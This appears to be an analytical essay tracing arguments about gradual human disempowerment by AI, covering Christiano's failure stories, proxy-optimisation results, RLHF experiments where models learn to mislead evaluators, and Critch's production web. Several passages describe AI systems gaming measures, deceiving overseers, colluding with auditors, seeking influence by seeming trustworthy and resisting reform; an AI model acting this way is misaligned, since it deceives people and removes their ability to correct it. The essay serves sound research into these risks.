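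Complexity matters because it rules out small corrections. Clerks who understand the payment rules can change a bad one and leave the rest running. If the rules were as tangled as Weizenbaum's patched programs, nobody could tell which decisions were safe to override, and people would have to accept all of them or stop everything. So Kaczynski needs both complexity and dependence to conclude that people would have "no practical choice" but to accept every decision. Dependence matters more to his argument, because a society that could get by without its machines would not need to understand them, at least until they did some harm that nobody could undo.

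In the paragraph of the manifesto before he describes the drift, Kaczynski assumes that machines do everything better than people and that no human effort is necessary, so nobody can go on strike. People's only remaining power is to switch the machines off, and they face the same problem as Butler's Victorians, who would starve if they destroyed their machines. Kaczynski doesn't consider whether people might keep some manual backups, or several competing systems that they could switch off one at a time. He gives a good reason why they might neglect to, since each new delegation brings better results, but this doesn't show that they will.

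Kurzweil agreed that industrialisation had done serious damage, but he rejected Kaczynski's alternative of giving up modern technology because there were too many people and too little nature left to return to. His objection to the remedy is sound, but in making it he concedes much of the diagnosis, because a population too large to live without its technology already depends on it in much the way the end of the passage describes.

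His more hopeful answer was that people would merge with their machines, at first through neural implants, until by the end of the twenty-first century there was no clear distinction between humans and computers. People could then follow complex decisions because they would have the machines' abilities. This might well restore understanding, but whether it would also restore control depends on who makes the implants and who can alter them, since people would rely on implants even more than on external machines.

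Joy wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He mainly feared things that can copy themselves, such as engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots, so his essay says little about drift. But giving up a technology is easiest before anyone relies on it, and in that respect his proposal fits the argument about drift better than Kurzweil's does. Joy also reported that the computer designer Danny Hillis expected people to merge with machines gradually and get used to it. Hillis apparently found this reassuring, although in Kaczynski's account people drift into dependence by gradually getting used to things.

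John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists" (2000). They objected that Joy had predicted the future of the technologies without accounting for the governments, courts, markets and social movements that shape a technology as it develops. A forecast that ignores these, they argued, will make any technology look unstoppable. One of their examples was genetically modified food, which had seemed certain to spread until public opposition forced companies to retreat.

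Few of the shoppers who refused genetically modified food could have explained how to modify a gene. They succeeded because the companies needed their money and the shoppers could buy something else. This is good evidence that people can resist a technology they don't understand, and that Kaczynski and Joy gave such resistance too little weight. It is weaker evidence about the last stage of the drift, when people have nothing else to buy.

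## 2019: measurable goals outrun human reasoning in "What failure looks like"

In Kaczynski's account of drift, people hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Christiano (2019) questioned this in *What failure looks like*, arguing that the machines may decide better only by the measures people happen to have. His post describes a slow loss of control in Part I and a sudden one in Part II. Both scenarios assume that AI spreads through society over some years and that people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their makers want. In the comments, however, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome people solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

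### Goals that trial and error can't reach

Part I begins with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. Someone could try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of his behaviour and search it for whatever will win his vote. These methods suit any goal that people can measure easily and soon, but not the goal of helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because her effect on the society he wants to live in may take decades to appear. Until then, there are no successes to count. Christiano argues that for such goals people need to understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well. They still learn from data, but they need this understanding to know what to learn from it.

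"What failure looks like" contrasts several easy goals with the harder ones they resemble. It is easier to persuade someone than to help her find out what is true, and easier to make her feel less uncertain than to increase her knowledge. It is also easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to improve people's lives, to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and to increase wealth on paper than effective control over resources.

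Institutions were pursuing easily measured goals long before machine learning. CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime, also informs officers' pay and promotion. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) reports that recorded crime in New York was down 80 per cent one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke's source is a podcast, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even by the officers' estimate, crime fell a great deal, and a bad proxy is hard to argue against when it exaggerates a real improvement.

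Machine learning widens the gap because it makes it possible to try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. Christiano thinks that human deliberation about the future strongly influences where society goes, but that it will grow weaker compared with reasoning honed by trial and error.

### The best of a thousand options

A small calculation shows what happens when people search hard for the best option using a flawed measure. Suppose a city must choose one of 1,000 proposed programmes against crime, whose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The city can't see the true values, so it picks the programme with the highest score. Each score is the programme's true value plus a normally distributed error that is independent of the true value.

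The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so a city that could see true values would get a programme worth about 3.2. If the error has standard deviation *e*, the scores have standard deviation √(1 + *e*²), and the highest score averages 3.24 × √(1 + *e*²). On average, 1/(1 + *e*²) of that score is true value and the rest is lucky error.

| Programmes searched | Standard deviation of the error | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
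|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

The badly measured programme scores more than twice as high as the better measured one but is worth less than half as much. A city that ranked its departments by score would therefore rank the worst-measured one highest. Searching a thousand times harder adds about 5 to the score and 0.5 to the value.

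If the city knew how large the error was, it could divide every score by ten and avoid disappointment. It would still pick the same programme, because that wouldn't change the order of the scores. To choose better, it needs better measurements. Averaging nine separate scores, each with an error of 3, gives one score with an error of 1, and the winner is then worth 2.3 instead of 1.0. But this works only if the nine errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if all nine scores came from the same police reports.

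The calculation leaves out the most worrying part of Christiano's story. In the calculation, choosing by score never does worse on average than choosing at random, and more searching always helps a little, so the city gets less than it expected but isn't harmed. It also assumes that the programmes don't change in response to being measured. In a real city, a programme might lower reported crime by frightening people out of reporting it.

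### From disappointment to harm

Christiano expects corporations to deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, but eventually to make most of that profit through manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. Police forces would reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislation would appear to address real problems, eventually by undermining people's ability to perceive them.

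In Winner's and Weizenbaum's accounts, people lost understanding as a side effect of systems growing and being patched. In most of Christiano's examples, confusing people is one of the easiest ways to raise the score. If he is right, these systems become harder to explain to the public even if they don't become more complicated, because they get better at whatever keeps the public content.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when maximising a proxy does net harm. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a machine maximises a measure that omits at least one of them. Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of these four. Their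 squares can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the machine maximises those.

Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the machine shifts attention towards what it measures, all four reach 5 and the total rises to 20, the highest possible. The machine continues until revenue and engagement reach 7 and the other two have dropped to 1, which brings the total back to 16. If diversity and well-being can fall to 0, revenue and engagement end at about 7.07 each, for a total of 14.1. This last step raises the machine's own measure from 14 to 14.1 and lowers the designer's total by almost 2.

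Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles anywhere, every attribute that the measure omits ends at its lowest possible value. As long as some of an omitted attribute is left, the machine can give up a little more of it to gain on something the measure counts. They also give a condition under which the total becomes arbitrarily bad. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some neglected attribute must be able to fall low enough.

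In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall. In Neth's example, a world starts with 2 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, and a machine maximises happiness alone. The world ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better overall than the start. If the world had started with 3 units of each, the same machine would have made it worse. The condition is too strong because it excludes values under which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies fail under those values too.

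Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds if the proxy omits something that isn't at its minimum today, and if every achievable world with that thing at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. Policing seems to meet this condition, because hardly any improvement in the crime figures would make up for witnesses becoming completely unwilling to talk to the police.

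Both results concern the long run, and neither shows how soon the harm arrives. Real institutions also rarely push a measure to its limit, because budgets run out and managers move on. But even a slightly wrong measure can eventually do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy adds a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage, and the best policy under that proxy is to stay there instead of going on to the real goal. Christiano's investors, whose wealth grows on paper, are in a similar position.

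### Repairing the proxies

In Christiano's story, people notice for a while when a proxy is failing, improve it and forbid the worst abuses. One commenter on his post, Donald Hobson, imagined a system that cuts reported crime by making the report forms longer. He thought people would quickly see through this and would patch the system many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed. OpenAI made a repair of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts, the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

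Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such repair can work indefinitely in theory. A person can make steady gains by changing the measure so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and leaves them able to adjust its goal. In the website example, the designer would put diversity and well-being into the measure once all four attributes had reached 5.

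Neth objects that this requires people to measure everything they care about, when they use proxies precisely because they can't. He considers a less demanding strategy of running the machine until things get worse, then switching it off and trying a better proxy. This only requires people to know whether life is getting better or worse. Even that can be difficult, because harm may appear years after its cause, and a war or drought can make things worse while the machine is doing good.

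Neth's strategy separates understanding whether an outcome is good from understanding how the system reaches its decisions, two things Christiano tends to treat as one. People need only the first, as in the waterworks example. The dangerous cases are those where the outcome itself is disputed or hidden, such as whether a legislature is solving problems or only seems to be.

Christiano thinks that repair eventually "becomes too challenging for human reasoning to solve directly". People then give that job to machines too, which also learn by trial and error from something easy to measure, perhaps over a longer period. For example, a system that polices manipulation might aim to reduce how many people say they feel manipulated. Eventually, millions of systems with simple goals oppose large attempts at reform. They don't have to conspire, because a reform that would lower many systems' scores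 gives each of them a separate reason to work against it.

This is the least supported step in Part I. Even if people fail to repair the proxies unaided, some automated repairers might not share the original flaw. People could judge a repairer by surprise inspections, or by how its decisions look to a jury ten years later. Carl Shulman, another commenter, objected that people with partly aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI. Christiano's argument depends on machines becoming good at gaming measures before they become good at helping people improve them, and he doesn't show that they will.

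Christiano is more persuasive about why nobody would be able to say when things had gone wrong. Wiener's bottle manufacturer at least finds out when he goes bankrupt, whereas in Part I people really do get richer for a while. Many of them vaguely sense that something is wrong, but their pushes for reform are poorly aimed. Educated people stay divided because the harm resembles familiar things such as corporate lobbying, and because one can argue in good faith that the machines' aims are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano added in the comments that videos of this world would still look fine to people, and that they would have to grasp facts beyond human comprehension to recognise the problem. He developed this situation in a later story.

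Early in Part I, people would probably regain control if they regained only their understanding, because they still run the institutions and keep repairing them as long as they can see what is wrong. If they had only leverage, they would make the misdirected reforms that Christiano describes. Lost understanding is therefore a cause of disempowerment in his story, more clearly than in Butler's or Kaczynski's. Later, understanding would no longer be enough. Christiano writes that states which really put on the brakes would fall behind economically and militarily, and this would be true even if their citizens understood everything.

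### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested one step in this argument with real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People rate a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly, so it is learning to get approval, which is a proxy for being right.

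In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge which answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model on ratings of arguments like these and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train on, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had relied on two or three simple tests of their own in a pilot study.

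| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. After the models were trained on the specific ratings, evaluators judged them wrongly more than half the time. The evaluators worked as hard as before. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one comparison,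 a program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones.

Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues also tested a technique that detects deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their models.

The experiment shows that training for approval can damage the judgement it relies on, but not that the damage is irreparable. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people much less often. The researchers could do this because they had reliable answers from people who had worked without time limits, whereas Christiano is concerned with questions for which nobody has such answers. The experiment also used small models and simple verdicts of right or wrong, and evaluators had only three minutes to check an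 argument about a long passage. Giving them an hour would be a simple remedy, but it wouldn't be practical for a company with millions of answers to rate.

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent. On one benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in social media engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the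 models were instructed to stay truthful. These settings are close to Christiano's examples of corporations and legislators, although simulated voters may be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

People who can't check a model's answer themselves may try questioning the model. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?", which adds no information, changed between 4 and 11 per cent of answers. If those changes are responses to pressure and not corrections, they give the person very little evidence about which answer was right.

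### Why the outcome would be permanent

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days or weeks, so a bad proxy doesn't by itself cause a lasting disaster. Clarke thought Christiano hadn't explained why people would be unable to fix the proxies later, and suggested five mechanisms that could prevent them from doing so.

Clarke expected three mechanisms to delay a response. The first is short-term incentives. A police chief may realise that a predictive algorithm is unfair and keep it anyway, because dropping it would raise the crime figures that decide his career. The second is lobbying against regulation by powerful people who profit from such systems. The third is real ambiguity about whether anything is wrong, which is greater because optimists can point to figures while pessimists have only a feeling. Clarke expected two other mechanisms to make the loss permanent. One is dependence,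 together with the loss of skills. If most doctors and lawyers are AI systems, society will close most of the schools that train human ones. The other is opposition from the systems themselves.

Lost understanding matters much more for the ambiguity than for the incentives, where it hardly matters, since the police chief knows what is wrong. Clarke's historical cases are similar. He cites the argument that farming made people less healthy for thousands of years, and says they couldn't return to foraging because there were too many of them and they had probably lost some of the skills. Even if they had relearned those skills, there would still have been too many people to live by foraging.

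His closest parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi knowing that it would bring more settlers. Trade made the Māori better off at first, but by the time British aims had clearly diverged from theirs, the British were strong enough to use confiscation and war. Even a chief who foresaw all of this would have needed guns to survive his neighbours. The Māori could probably have stopped the process only by acting together early, which would have required most of the chiefs to see where it was leading.

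Rohin Shah, replying to Clarke, thought dependence and opposition were the main reasons to expect a permanent loss. Opposition is the stronger reason, because a society that depends on its AI systems can still correct them one at a time if they don't resist, as YouTube did when it changed a recommendation algorithm that originally maximised clicks. Clarke expected the form of resistance to depend on how general the systems are. A narrow police system that minimises complaints before the end of each day might better protect people who don't complain. A more general one could divide its critics or cut funding for research into better goals.

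Clarke argued that people eventually caught the manipulation of CompStat because human institutions are at least partly open to inspection, and that machine learning systems are less so. Shah replied that these systems are easier to interpret than human beings, so replacing employees one by one needn't make an institution harder to understand, though replacing a whole institution with one system might. Another commenter pointed out that one can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but that it is harder to question Facebook's algorithm. Clarke accepted that replacing employees one by one fitted Christiano's story better, but suspected that competition would favour designs unlike any human organisation, which outsiders might find hard to understand.

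It is also unclear how bad the permanent state would be. Clarke described possibilities ranging from slow extinction to a future where lives are much better than today's and the only loss is that humanity uses less of the universe than it could have. He thought Christiano meant something in between, where people keep some influence but their values are only one force among many.

### Part II: a failure people can't recover from

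Christiano saw Part I mainly as the last period when people could still act, and said in the comments that it might last only about a year before AI systems took over by force. Part II explains how control could be lost suddenly. Training tries out enormous numbers of policies (ways of behaving) and keeps those that perform well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake would be kept, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such policies, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default.

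Influence-seeking AI systems would be hard to remove. If people give more power to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way for an influence-seeker to get power. To weed these systems out, somebody has to understand them better than they understand the tests. Judging the results might have been enough in Part I, but here people need insight into the individual AI systems, because an influence-seeker produces good results while it is still making itself useful.

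Some systems fail early and visibly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. But if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to prompt a larger response. Meanwhile they rely more and more on automation, until they could no longer recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to behave well. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes a few automated systems fail. The disturbance takes other systems outside the conditions they were trained in, and those fail too. People are left facing sophisticated systems that they probably can't get rid of. Christiano also describes a version without any visible collapse, in which military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect.

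The catastrophe in Part II would be obvious, whereas people in Part I might argue for decades about whether there had been one. But the point of no return in Part II comes before the catastrophe, when society can no longer manage without its machines, and society might look no different when it passes that point. A country could look for that point by running its payments or power grid without AI for a week and seeing what breaks, even if it didn't understand its AI systems. To pass such a test, it would need to depend less on machines, which Christiano thought would take a deliberate, large-scale effort and might be very expensive.

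## 2020 to 2023: the production web, where people understand too late

A country that can run its power grid for a week without AI has some control over its AI systems, even if nobody there understands them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 report by the AI researchers Critch and Krueger, treats understanding and control as separate abilities. It surveys 29 lines of technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction. It describes people's dealings with AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more systems.

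### Comprehension, instruction and control

According to Critch and Krueger, delegation requires three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey what the system should do, whether by writing code, supplying data or typing a request. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by shutting the system down or dismantling it. Similarly, a chief executive who delegates to an employee needs some idea of what he can do and has to explain what she wants from him. She also needs to be able to cancel his building pass if he starts behaving erratically, even if she doesn't know why.

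People can survive losing their understanding of a system as long as they can still shut it down. But Critch and Krueger warn that shutting it down may become politically impossible if something like food distribution depends on it. They add that some machines, such as the internet, are hard to switch off because nobody owns them.

Comprehension becomes harder when many people delegate to many systems. Critch and Krueger expect this situation to arise soon after anyone builds a powerful system that serves one person well, because others will want a share in it or will copy it. People then need to understand systems that belong to others, who may want privacy, so outsiders get few chances to inspect them and have to choose their questions carefully. One proposal is to agree on thresholds of computing power or data above which outsiders may inspect a developer, much as some American farm regulations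 apply only to farms above a certain size.

Access to each system isn't enough to understand how the systems behave together, as in the earlier example of forty lenders whose models respond to one another. Even a single owner of a fleet of AI systems would need new ways to describe their combined behavior, and might have to decipher the messages they exchange. In the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing traders' algorithms interacted in ways that nobody had planned.

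ARCHES also calls an AI technology "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse this, even if they all agreed. A whole economy could meet the definition. Suppose autonomous corporations take over finance and manufacturing, then mining, oil drilling and forestry, until they can sustain and expand an economy without people. Humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over them, and this could happen while people understood exactly what was going on. Since nobody had built this economy as a whole, nobody would have been responsible for making it safe.

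### From office software to a closed economy

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) turned this possibility into a story about a "production web" in which people's confusion plays a large part. The story begins when competing software companies sell management assistants that study a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and resolve some conflicts between colleagues. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, including some chief executives.

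The most automated firms negotiate faster and more creatively than the rest. Companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin trading with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, and the group eventually needs nothing from outside companies. One company in the group develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

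Meanwhile, people lose track of what the firms are doing. Each firm is loosely trying to maximise production, but its real objective is a large and opaque network of parameters left over from the early days of the management software. The firms switch to purely digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow. Auditors learn very little after that, because there are no payments in ordinary money to follow. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Nobody can make a legal case against the firms, because the test in antitrust law is whether consumers are better off, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

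People "eventually realize with collective certainty" that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the firms' facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to people's basic needs, so nobody can stop the firms. They no longer have to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, gradually run out.

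### Different steps, same ending

Critch calls this version 1a and describes two variants. Humanity dies out in all three versions. In version 1b, engineers automate their jobs before managers do, and some companies use the new coding software to build automated negotiators. In version 1c, banks keep up with the firms by automating themselves. Regulators demand regular reports on what the firms and their banks spend, how the spending serves the firms' objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their own rules or become insignificant.

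Critch uses the variants to introduce the idea of a robust agent-agnostic process. Such a process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step, and it recovers when somebody disturbs it. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if different people take the lead or somebody wanders off and catches up. Persuading one person to eat elsewhere may be harder than persuading the whole group. In the production web, the process is competition to produce. If a government shut down one automated company, its rivals would still be under pressure to automate, and one of them would take over its business. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk is similar, but Critch thinks they say little about the feedback that keeps such a process going.

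Critch chose the ending that all three stories share, so the stories don't show that the process is robust. He varied which jobs go first and whether the banks adapt, but in every version governments fail to agree on a limit, which is the assumption a sceptic would want to vary. Critch doesn't claim that all such processes are harmful. He mentions organisations that manage hazardous technology reliably, and attributes part of their success to routines that keep working regardless of who is on duty.

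### Certainty without power

By the end of version 1a, people again understand at least where the firms are taking them, but they have not regained control. This is half of the restoration test. For the other half, suppose that the firms needed human workers again, but people still had no idea what the firms were aiming at. People would have little reason to strike while goods were cheap and plentiful. Once wells ran dry and harvests failed, they would have a very good reason, even if they knew nothing about the firms' parameters. So at this stage lost understanding is mostly a symptom, and leverage is more useful than understanding, provided that the damage becomes obvious before it is irreversible.

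A lack of understanding may still have been a cause earlier on. Before the web closed, the firms bought supplies from outsiders and used human-run banks, so people could put pressure on them by withholding supplies or banking services. To use this leverage in time, people needed to know only whether the firms would soon be able to manage without them. Suppose a statistics office found that the automated firms bought 30 per cent of their supplies from outside the group one year, 12 per cent the next and 3 per cent the year after. The trend would be clear even to people who didn't understand the software. The percentage is a crude guide, since one component that only outsiders can make may give them more leverage than many replaceable supplies. On this reading, people lose control because they don't recognise their last chance to use their leverage until it has gone.

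Version 1c counts against this reading to some extent. Regulators there ask for much of the information that is missing in version 1a, and some citizens ask their governments to shut the web down before people are collectively certain. The governments find that this would take a civil war against the companies and everybody who depends on them. Any country that acts alone also falls behind. But Critch doesn't say that the regulators learn much from the reports, and the boards are as confused as before. So the variant shows that demanding information may not be enough, but it leaves open whether having the information early would help.

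Understanding would have to be collective as well as early to stop the production web. A few worried citizens in each country can be right about the web for years without being able to stop it, because each government wants to know that the others will act too. In story 1d, a much faster version, automated companies delay this shared understanding by feeding almost everyone news articles that favour the new economy and by giving people free houses and cars. Only well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers notice how much of the economy these companies influence.

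### Whether competition is enough

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano objected that competition doesn't explain the ending. A firm whose AI systems did what its shareholders wanted would automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as any other. It would then use the proceeds to benefit its shareholders, who presumably want to survive. He asked how the firm could lose that aim if every machine in it shared the aim, and why the automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. To Christiano, the story looked like an ordinary failure to make AI systems do what their owners want.

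Critch replied that the board would already have told the chief executive to stop consulting it. In his account, they meet regularly at first, and the board corrects decisions it doesn't like. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board gives them up, even if the chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch also objected to calling systems simply aligned or misaligned, because small imperfections compound. He pointed out that 0.9999 to the power of a million is practically zero.

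That calculation assumes that every small departure compounds and nobody corrects any of them. A board could correct a chief executive's small departures once a year, as long as the executive still handed over the company's money on request. Christiano considered a system misaligned if it took his property and didn't return it when he asked, even if it kept him happy from day to day. This seems right, so Critch's reply better explains how the boards lose track of their companies than why they can't get them back.

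Christiano also thought that firms could look after people while losing very little competitiveness. He estimated that if investors save 99 per cent of their income on average, someone who saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well would see their share of the world's wealth fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is closer to a third.) Either way, the person ends up thousands of times richer. He thought that war or insecure property rights were more likely to cause harm than slow competition of this kind.

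Critch answered that a subculture devoted to power could grow inside a society with better values, so subtly that leaders never meet to restrain it. He thought rival societies would then copy it to keep up. Christiano asked why this subculture would be better at gaining influence, and they didn't settle the question. Another commenter thought Critch had exaggerated how efficient companies have to be, since large ones can remain inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against them.

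Carl Shulman's objection was more about understanding. He argued that if AI advisers were honest with the people they served, they would tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated competition was going to kill them. The United States, China and a few others could then force a slowdown, for much the same reason that they have avoided nuclear war. In his view, AI that reliably serves its users would therefore give people the early understanding that those in the story lack. This requires advisers that can recognise the danger and report it honestly, and leaders who believe them. Critch remained worried. His personal estimates in 2021 were at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction this century through a race in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power.

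Competition could plausibly make boards stop asking questions. But the firms would stop serving their owners only if the AI systems disobeyed the owners or the owners could not enforce their claims. Rohin Shah noticed a resemblance to a story that Christiano published in April 2021. He thought that the production web needed both poor coordination and poor alignment, and would no longer be very plausible if people largely fixed either. Even if the firms were perfectly obedient, people who own no shares would need some other way to influence the firms.

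### The 2023 version

Critch and Russell (2023) retold the story in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, as an example of harm for which no single group is responsible. In this version, the management software learns its objectives by imitating human business leaders, and ends up with a vague mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status. This partly answers Christiano's question about how the aim of benefiting shareholders disappears, since the software may never have had it. But this answer relies on the firms being misaligned from the start, which was Christiano's diagnosis.

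The order of events is the same. Critch and Russell write that the story reaches a turning point that is "difficult for the characters in it to perceive". After that the web does more harm than good, but the change is so gradual that people struggle to organise against it, and eventually they can't reverse it. Auditors again learn little, this time because there are no accessible records that a human can read.

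The ending is less final. People have to decide when and how to stop the web by physical means, and in the best case they succeed but suffer decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst case they fight a war against the companies, or die out before they can organise a defence. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier sentence in which people are "unable to stop them from operating". If the best case is possible, people still have leverage, but using it would be as painful as it was for Butler's Victorians, who could destroy their machines only by starving. Understanding the problem sooner would then help, even if it were still quite late, because a shutdown does more harm as people become more dependent. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and have to protect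 the trees to survive.

Their own analysis of the story has four steps. AI spreads while it is useful to its users. Competition then leads institutions to hand over control, both to work faster and to trade with other automated firms. People fail to agree on when and how much to slow down. Finally, the closed web has no economic reason to protect human well-being. Lack of understanding is not one of these steps, although it could be one reason people fail to agree.

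Understanding is much more prominent in the remedies. Critch and Russell compare harmful algorithms to lead in food, which can damage people's mental health over time even though nobody can detect it in any one meal. Consumers rely on regulators to test for it. Similarly, they want one or more institutions to monitor how computing systems interact across the world and to assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect what they call the algorithmic economy. They suggest that a diagram of the global economy, drawn in a language like the one engineers use to document IT systems, might reveal a production web.

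Such an institution could notice the turning point without understanding every firm's software. But it would have to give its warning while the firms still depended on outsiders. Governments would then have to agree on what to do, and in the story people fail to agree.

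## 2021: judging by results, and the point where warnings can no longer be checked

An institution that watches the economy for a production web is useful only if somebody can tell whether its warnings are true. In April 2021, soon after Critch described the production web, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In it, people build an excellent warning system but eventually can't tell its true warnings from its false ones. The AI systems pursue what their training rewarded, which is outcomes that look good to people, even people with a lot of help judging them.

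### From judging designs to judging results

At the start of the story, AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, and help design the next factories. Investors don't know whether they are in a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up, and people can still make sense of events. American defence officials have no idea what a war would look like. Their priority is to keep the American boom as fast as China's.

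Then the work becomes too hard to assess. People can't say why one robot design is better than another, or whether a factory has given up too much robustness to save money. The case for an investment rests on strange predictions about the whole economy over the next six months. So people start judging by results. They approve a system because its measured outcomes look good, even though they can't assess how it produced them. For example, they see that Amazon pays its shareholders, customers like the products, and American cities survive the war games.

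Some of the good results are fake. One AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter that brought in no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it still look fine. People discover these frauds and fix them without much trouble. They penalise any system whose success later proves fraudulent, and they also watch the city by satellite. They then audit the auditors and install so many cameras that a hundred others would see an attack on any one of them.

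Critics of "What failure looks like" objected that people would notice bad proxies and fix them. In the 2021 story, people do this competently for years, and the systems learn to avoid any trick that people would eventually discover. Avoiding those tricks is about as good as avoiding harm, as long as people can discover nearly every harm.

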